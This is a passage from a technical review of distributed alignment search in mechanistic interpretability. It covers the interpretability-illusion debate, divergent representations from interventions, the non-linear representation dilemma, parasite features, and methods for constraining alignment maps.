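In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues argue that DAS found nothing in the MLP layer. They consider an IIA of 4 per cent a failed search, since the model gets over 90 per cent of the prompts right. When they repeated the experiment, they got an IIA of 70 per cent in the residual stream and 4 per cent in the MLP layer, and they interpret the contrast as DAS working properly. They add that a large percentage decrease in logit difference can be trivial.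 If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50 per cent, but the answer stays the same.

The actual prompts differ from that example, though. Their odds start at 27 to 1, so a 46.7 per cent decrease in the logit difference leaves odds of about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues point out that several heads carry the position signal, so one component may matter even if it can't change the answer alone. This is a fair defence of their measure. But someone who judged the hypothesis by IIA would have rejected the MLP direction, so the experiment is weak evidence that a high IIA can mislead.

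### Does the nullspace check work?

Wu and colleagues also object to removing the nullspace part of a direction as a test for illusions. Makelov and colleagues consider neuron 3 the faithful direction in the toy network, but part of it lies in the nullspace of the output weights. If neuron 3 rises by 2 and neuron 2 falls by 1, the output stays the same. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). With a base of 1 and a source of 5, Wu and colleagues calculate that a swap along this remainder produces 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20 per cent of the effect remains, so neuron 3 fails the test.

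The 20 per cent figure depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues swap along the subspace that the remainder spans, which means rescaling the remainder to length one. The activations are then (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so the full effect remains. Rescaling therefore removes Wu and colleagues' objection in this example, although they state that it would strengthen it.

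Their broader complaint still holds for the toy network. After rescaling, both the illusory direction and the faithful one keep their full effect, because the output weights respond to only one direction and both remainders lie along it. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40 per cent of its effect, twice as much as the faithful one. The check therefore can't identify the illusion in the example that introduced it. The check is more informative in GPT-2 Small, where the MLP layer's output matrix preserves 768 directions, most of them unrelated to a name's position.

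### Are such directions common?

Makelov and colleagues expect to find an illusory direction in almost any MLP layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The MLP layer reads the whole stream, including the signal, so its hidden neurons will vary with the variable, including in the large nullspace. The output matrix can write to every direction in the residual stream, so some pattern of hidden activity would reproduce the signal that later components use. Both conditions can hold even if the MLP layer does nothing useful with the variable.

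One study ran DAS on an MLP layer with random weights and added the resulting change to the output of the real layer. The direction it found reduced the logit difference even more than the one found in the real layer. Since a random layer hasn't learned anything about the task, this is probably the study's best evidence that a swap can succeed because of where a layer sits in the network rather than what it computes.

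Alternatively, the real MLP layer might contain two subspaces that both carry the variable but cancel each other out. A swap along one of them would disrupt the cancellation. Makelov and colleagues can't rule this out, and they note that researchers have found whole attention heads whose effects oppose those of others. But they think strong signals are unlikely to cancel almost exactly in every MLP layer along the route.

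Their second experiment tested factual recall in the larger GPT-2 XL. For each of 40 pairs of facts, they trained a direction to change one answer to the other, for example to make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The swaps had a strong effect, which disappeared without the nullspace part. Replacing the whole MLP layer had a negligible effect.

This may explain why editing a fact through a small change to an MLP layer's output matrix can work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that, in a range of middle layers, such edits are approximately equivalent to an intervention along one direction, and that this intervention also depends on the direction's nullspace component.

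Wu and colleagues reply that training on a single pair of facts is a misuse of DAS. The direction only has to fit an algorithm that always returns the source's answer, and nobody tested it on other facts. This seems right, and it leaves a gap in the evidence, since neither experiment produced an illusory subspace with a high IIA on held-out inputs. That result would most worry a careful user of DAS. IIA was low in the test with new names and templates, and the test with successful swaps had no new examples.

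The two sides agree that such directions are common but disagree about whether "illusion" is the right word for them. Wu and colleagues regard them as facts about the geometry of representations and argue that the toy network has two correct abstractions, one for each direction. This is reasonable if the hypothesis only concerns how the network behaves under swaps. But an MLP direction that works even with random weights doesn't support a hypothesis about how the network computes its answer on ordinary inputs.

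Geiger, who introduced DAS and co-signed the reply, also co-authored the shorter version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) published at ICLR. This version reports the same results for GPT-2 Small and still calls them an illusion, but it adds that the effect appears strongest when DAS overfits to a small dataset, which is close to the reply's objection about factual recall. Its main text omits the concession about rotated axes and the longer discussion of why the word "illusion" is justified.

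Both versions recommend running DAS on the residual stream, because every earlier contribution at that token position has to pass through it. They also recommend gathering evidence beyond the final output. In GPT-2 Small, this evidence covered which components write to the direction, which ones read from it, and what it does in ordinary text. Much of it depended on Wang and colleagues' earlier analysis of the task, and most hypotheses tested with DAS have no such analysis to draw on.

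### Activations outside the natural range

Intervening on a dormant direction is one way to produce a *divergent representation*, an activation outside the range that the network produces on its own. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies when interventions cause this divergence and whether it matters. Christopher Potts, one of its co-authors, also co-authored DAS and the reply.

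They first proved that swapping coordinates can take an activation out of its natural range even in very simple cases. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of a source at $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of a base at $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the origin and so outside the disc. More generally, every swap stays within the natural range only if every value of one coordinate can occur with every value of the others.

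The same reasoning applies to the rotated coordinates in DAS. The AND network meets the condition, since its two inputs can take any combination of values. Variables in a language model are often correlated, so some swaps will create combinations that never occur naturally. The proof doesn't establish how often this happens or how far outside the range the result is.

Grant and colleagues therefore measured the divergence in the Boundless DAS experiment on Alpaca. They used the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance the points in one set would have to move to turn it into the other. This distance was larger between natural and swapped activations than between two sets of natural ones. They found the same for two other common kinds of intervention, so the problem isn't specific to DAS.

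Divergence isn't necessarily harmful. If an activation differs from a natural one only in the nullspace of everything that follows, the network gives the same output for both. This is true of both successful swaps in the toy network. Neither (1, 0, 5) nor (3, 2, 1) occurs naturally, but the output weights produce the same output from each as from (5, 0, 5), which does occur naturally. The second swap would still mislead someone who wanted to know which neuron carries the input. Grant and colleagues therefore argue that whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim the intervention is supposed to support.

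They call a divergence "pernicious" when it activates a hidden pathway that is inactive on natural inputs. In one of their constructed examples, a network has three hidden units and assigns an input to class A if their sum is positive. Natural members of class A activate the first or second unit, and no natural input activates the third. Adding the average difference between the classes to a member of class B changes its classification to A, as intended. But for one kind of input it does this only by activating the third unit, so the success is weak evidence of how the network normally recognises class A.

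A hidden pathway can also have effects that an experiment misses if it never varies the context. Grant and colleagues extended the example with a third class, C, and an extra value supplied by the context. When this value is low, the network assigns the altered input to class A and the intervention looks successful. When it is 0.9, the network assigns the altered input to class C, although no natural input would be in class C at that value.

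To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a second term to the DAS loss. For each swap, they find natural inputs that already have the combination of variable values that the swap is meant to create, and average their activations to get a target $h_{\mathrm{CL}}$. The extra term, called the counterfactual latent loss, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert h^{*} - h_{\mathrm{CL}}\rVert^{2} - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(h^{*}, h_{\mathrm{CL}}).$$

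The loss term is small when the swapped activation is close to the target and points in a similar direction. In the Alpaca experiment, giving this term a small weight reduced the divergence without lowering interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

They also tried a version that applies only to the subspaces of the hypothesised variables and replaces the usual DAS loss. They tested it on a small classifier whose ten classes were arranged on a grid of two features. The new loss reduced the earth mover's distance along those features from 0.032 to 0.007, with an IIA of 0.999, compared with 0.997 for the usual loss. It also did better when they trained the alignment on closely spaced classes and tested it on widely spaced ones, or the reverse. Across 30 training runs, an increase of 0.1 in the distance was associated with a drop of about 3.4 percentage points in IIA on the unfamiliar classes.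 This suggests that divergence does practical harm, at least in a synthetic task where the experimenters knew the right features in advance.

The loss penalises both harmless and harmful divergence, and Grant and colleagues warn that a smaller distance doesn't guarantee that no hidden pathway is active. A short movement along a dormant direction can matter more than a long one in the nullspace. The targets also depend on the hypothesis under test, because the high-level causal model determines which natural inputs count as having the right values. Grant and colleagues didn't try the loss on the MLP direction in GPT-2 Small, which would be an obvious test of whether it can prevent an illusion.

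## How flexible the alignment map may be

Causal abstraction doesn't require the alignment map to be a rotation. Standard DAS adds that restriction because of the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that networks encode each piece of information in a linear subspace of their activations. If the hypothesis is right, then for any variable the network encodes, there is a rotation that can isolate it.

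Some small networks are known to represent causal variables non-linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe recurrent networks, trained to repeat a sequence of symbols, that store a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's length. When the same symbol occurs at two positions, both values lie on one line, so no rotation can separate them. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model.

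Denis Sutter, Julian Minder, Thomas Hofmann and Tiago Pimentel proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the alignment map may be any invertible function, including a non-linear one, then under five assumptions every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network that solves the task. Under these conditions, a perfect alignment doesn't show which algorithm the network uses.

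### The theorem

The assumptions are:

1. One could list the possible inputs one by one. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer. Sutter and his co-authors prove that transformers with random weights almost surely have this property, if one ignores rounding.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation vector that would make the network give it.
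4. The network is deep and wide enough for each variable to have its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

None of these has anything to do with how the network arrives at its answers.

The idea of the proof is easiest to see with one variable $V$ in one layer. The map $R$ gives new coordinates to every activation vector that an input can produce, in such a way that each coordinate on its own identifies the input. There is room for this because there are more real numbers than inputs. Now swap the coordinate for $V$. The result combines $R_V(h(s))$, which identifies the source, with the remaining coordinates $R_0(h(b))$, which identify the base. Unless base and source are the same, no input produces this combination, so $R$ is free to send it back to any activation vector not already in use.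 The proof chooses one that gives the answer the algorithm predicts:

$$R^{-1}\big(R_V(h(s)),\ R_0(h(b))\big) = h', \qquad \text{where } \mathcal{L}(h') = \mathcal{H}_{s}(b).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(h')$ is the network's output when it continues from $h'$. The third assumption guarantees that a suitable $h'$ exists. Because the network is continuous, vectors close to $h'$ give the same output, so every pair of inputs can have its own vector and the map stays invertible.

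Such a map is a lookup table. Its builder must know the algorithm's output for every pair of inputs, and the network only reads out the result. Every swap between different inputs also creates an activation vector that no input produces.

This is the dilemma in the paper's title. Researchers who use only linear maps may miss variables that the network encodes non-linearly, but unrestricted maps can confirm any hypothesis, and there is no principled way to choose a level of flexibility in between.

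### Learning such maps in practice

A proof that a map exists doesn't show that gradient descent can find it. The four researchers therefore compared three options: searching for the best set of neurons without a map, using the usual linear map, and using a *reversible network*, a small neural network whose input can always be recovered from its output.

On the hierarchical equality task, linear maps gave the familiar pattern of IIA falling in the later layers. When the map was a ten-layer reversible network, IIA was close to perfect in all three layers, both for the two comparisons together and for "w = x" alone, so it no longer gave evidence about where the analysed network makes its comparisons. The most complex map still achieved an IIA above 80 per cent when the analysed network had random weights.

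The hypothesis that the network carries the identity of w stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of map, an apparent counterexample to the theorem. The trained network did keep the information, since no two of 1,280,000 inputs produced the same activations. The likely problem was that it placed inputs with the same values for the two comparisons very close together. In layer 3, the closest such pairs were about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.015 for pairs with different values. A map would have to separate these points to recover w, and the reversible network probably lacked the capacity. It couldn't get above 55 per cent even on its own training data, although it memorised a training set of only 1,000 examples with over 99 per cent accuracy.

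An experiment in the appendix is perhaps more worrying, because the researchers knew the right answer. The task was to decide whether "(A and B) or (B and C)" is true, where A, B and C are each a comparison of two objects. A network can compute the two "and" terms and combine them, or compute "A or C" and check it against B. The researchers trained one network to use the first method and another to use the second. Linear maps identified the right method both times, with almost perfect scores at the layer where training had put the variables, compared with about 75 and 65 per cent for the wrong method. With non-linear maps, the wrong method scored about as well as the right one.

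Language models gave the same result. The researchers used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the indirect object identification task, and looked for a variable that records the order of the names. Only the two largest models learned the task, yet with non-linear maps, IIA was about 100 per cent in randomly initialised models of all four sizes.

These random models violate the assumption that the network solves the task. The proof needs that assumption only when the activations don't change, such as in a swap between an input and itself, because the network then produces its usual output. Such pairs are presumably rare in a test set, so a random model can still score almost perfectly.

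In the 410-million-parameter model, which began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect from the start of training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training. Linear maps came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's accuracy on the task. This is encouraging for standard DAS, though linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that they also learn a little of the task.

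### What the theorem leaves open

The lookup table in the proof covers every possible pair of inputs. A researcher has only a sample, and a map that has memorised the sample should fail on new inputs. In the main Pythia experiment, the test sentences were new, but the names in them could have appeared in training. When the test used entirely different names, the researchers could no longer find an alignment in the random model. In the trained model, the non-linear map still scored perfectly and the linear map did reasonably well. So the perfect scores in random models probably depended on specific names.

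*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* is in part a reply to the theorem, and it makes generalisation the central issue. Geiger and colleagues don't dispute the result. They compare it to an older argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who held that almost any physical system implements any computation if the definition of implementation is loose enough. They are willing to say that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, since the map gives perfect control over the network in the algorithm's terms, but they argue that a claim of this kind can be true without explaining anything.

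They think a good explanation should predict what the network will do on inputs nobody has tried, or after further training. For example, a language model that really compares an amount with two prices should be able to do so in Turkish lira as well as dollars. An alignment that doesn't reflect how the network works gives no reason to expect this. They cite work by Jing Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on unfamiliar versions of a task.

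I think this is the right standard, but if a perfect IIA establishes only implementation in the minimal sense, IIA alone can't establish what most users of DAS want to know. Geiger and colleagues also write that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn the maps that the theorem guarantees exist. That is true of the hypothesis about w, but reversible networks learned almost perfect maps in the Pythia models.

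### Linear maps can mislead too

Standard DAS is linear, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. But *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linearity is a weaker defence than it seems.

When DAS swaps a single direction $q$, it measures the difference between source and base along $q$ and moves the base along the same $q$. A general invertible linear map can measure along one vector, $a$, and move along another, $p$:

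$$h^{*} = h(b) + p\,a^{\top}\big(h(s) - h(b)\big), \qquad a^{\top}p = 1.$$

The condition on the right is easy to meet, for example with $a = (1, 0.1)$ and $p = (0, 10)$ in two dimensions. The swap then responds mostly to differences in the first coordinate but changes only the second. If the first coordinate tracks the gender of a sentence's subject and the second controls whether the next verb is singular or plural, the swap makes gender appear to determine the verb's number. Sutter and colleagues call such a combination a *parasite feature*. A rotation can only approximate this effect by using a direction between $a$ and $p$, as in the illusions that Makelov and colleagues described.

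They prove that a parasite feature with a perfect score exists under fairly mild conditions. One direction must separate the inputs into two classes, and another must control the output. Let $D$ be the smallest distance between the classes along the separating direction and $S$ the largest distance within a class. Let $P$ be the largest push that any activation needs to change the output, and $G$ the smallest distance between an activation and the point where its output could change. The condition is then

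$$\frac{P}{D} < \frac{G}{S}.$$

A swap between classes has to magnify the difference by at least $P/D$ to change the output. A swap within a class magnifies differences of up to $S$ by the same factor, and the result must stay below $G$ to leave the output unchanged. These conditions are easy to meet when classes are tight and well separated. They do not require the network to connect the two directions. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter assumptions.

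In the experiments, the map was a rotation followed by a linear transformation of just two coordinates. On Pythia-1b, Sutter and colleagues trained it to impose the nonsensical rule that masculine subjects take "is" and feminine ones take "are". The trained map had strong effects on held-out sentences at many layers, while plain rotations had weaker and less consistent effects. Nobody would propose this rule as a hypothesis, so the rule in itself would not mislead anyone.

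Their other example is more troubling because it involves a plausible variable, the carried one in two-digit addition. Rotations had failed to isolate this variable in Llama-3.1 8B, but the slightly more flexible map succeeded. Yet the model's addition hardly depends on the two-dimensional subspace that this map found. When Sutter and colleagues deleted the subspace, accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Deleting random subspaces left accuracy at 99.1 per cent.

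They also moved activations to points throughout the two-dimensional space and recorded the outputs. For real subject-verb agreement in number, the original activations already lay in the regions that produced the matching verb. For the carry, the original activations differed along one direction, but the answer depended on a perpendicular direction, as expected of a parasite.

These results do not prove that the model has no carry variable, and a small effect from deletion is ambiguous because models can compensate for missing parts. The clearest successes also required a more flexible map than a rotation. Still, after only two coordinates were added, a search that had failed gave a misleading result.

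### Several algorithms in one network

Even a very rigid map may not single out one algorithm. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. In their main illustration, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. More than one algorithm can compute XOR from simpler operations. For example, one algorithm checks that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another checks, for each input, whether it is true while the other is false.

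Méloux and colleagues tested every set of neurons as a possible location for the variables of two candidate algorithms. Each algorithm reached an IIA of 100 per cent at several locations. The search used no rotation or gradient descent, so excessive freedom in the alignment map can't explain this result.

They ran a second set of tests in the opposite order, first finding parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own, then looking for interpretations of each part. They again found many parts that computed XOR perfectly, and several consistent interpretations for any one part.

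Finding the same algorithm in several places is not much of a problem, because a network can copy a variable from one layer to the next, and both copies will pass the test. Two different algorithms are harder to reconcile if each is supposed to be *the* way the network computes XOR. But networks this small have only four possible inputs, and a richer task would give more opportunities to tell the algorithms apart. Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation has to be unique, or whether it is enough that it lets us predict and control the network's behaviour.

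### Ways to limit the map

Researchers who trained probes faced a similar problem years earlier. A powerful enough probe can learn a property by itself, whether or not the network represents it. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks*, in which the same kind of probe is trained on arbitrary labels. If it does as well on these labels as on the real ones, its accuracy is little evidence that the network represents the property.

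*Refit the Probe* (2026) reports that probes for parity (whether a running count is odd or even) were at least 99.97 per cent accurate on the real labels. With labels shuffled between sequences, probes of the same capacity stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the 50 per cent baseline, so memorisation can't account for the real scores.

DAS lost its lead over linear probes in *CausalGym* when scores were adjusted using a control task of this kind. Such a control would rule out the claims that the theorem makes easy to support, because an unrestricted map can fit the control as well as the hypothesis, which would bring the adjusted score close to zero. The control is less effective against parasite features. The rule linking gender to "is" and "are" is in effect a control task, and success on it casts doubt on every high score from the same kind of map without identifying which scores are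 spurious.

Another option is to penalise complexity, for instance by measuring how much information is needed to describe the map, or by plotting accuracy against complexity instead of reporting a single score. This would rule out lookup tables, which grow with the number of input pairs. In the Pythia experiments it would also favour the trained model over the random one, which needed a much more complex map. But nobody knows how much complexity a given level of accuracy should justify, and a strict penalty would reject variables that a network really encodes in a complicated way. Parasite features would probably survive, because they need only a few more parameters than a rotation.

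Limiting how far the map may stretch the space would be more effective against them. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses such a limit in its definition of a representation, where linear maps may not lengthen any vector. If neither $a$ nor $p$ may be longer than 1, the condition $a^{\top}p = 1$ forces them to be the same vector. The map is then a rotation again, which cannot detect non-linear variables.

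Researchers can also choose better test inputs. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) found the same trade-off when it compared neural networks with people who pick the odd one out from a set of objects. More flexible mappings predicted people's choices better but made it harder to tell which network was the right model. One of its suggestions is to select inputs on which the rival models differ most. This should help with DAS when the maps are linear, but it would help less when they are non-linear, because each hypothesis gets its own map, and in the experiment with "and" and "or" non-linear maps could fit either algorithm.

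Held-out tests are common, but their value depends on what is held out. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS to look for the carry in four-digit addition, with 1,024 pairs of problems for training, 256 for choosing among candidates and 64 for the final evaluation. This split protects against memorised pairs and against picking a lucky run, although 64 pairs give only a rough estimate. It protects less against a spurious rule that holds for all problems of the same kind. The non-linear maps for the wrong algorithm worked on new inputs from the same distribution, and so did the map from gender to verbs. Changing the names was a harder test, and the alignment in the random Pythia model failed it.
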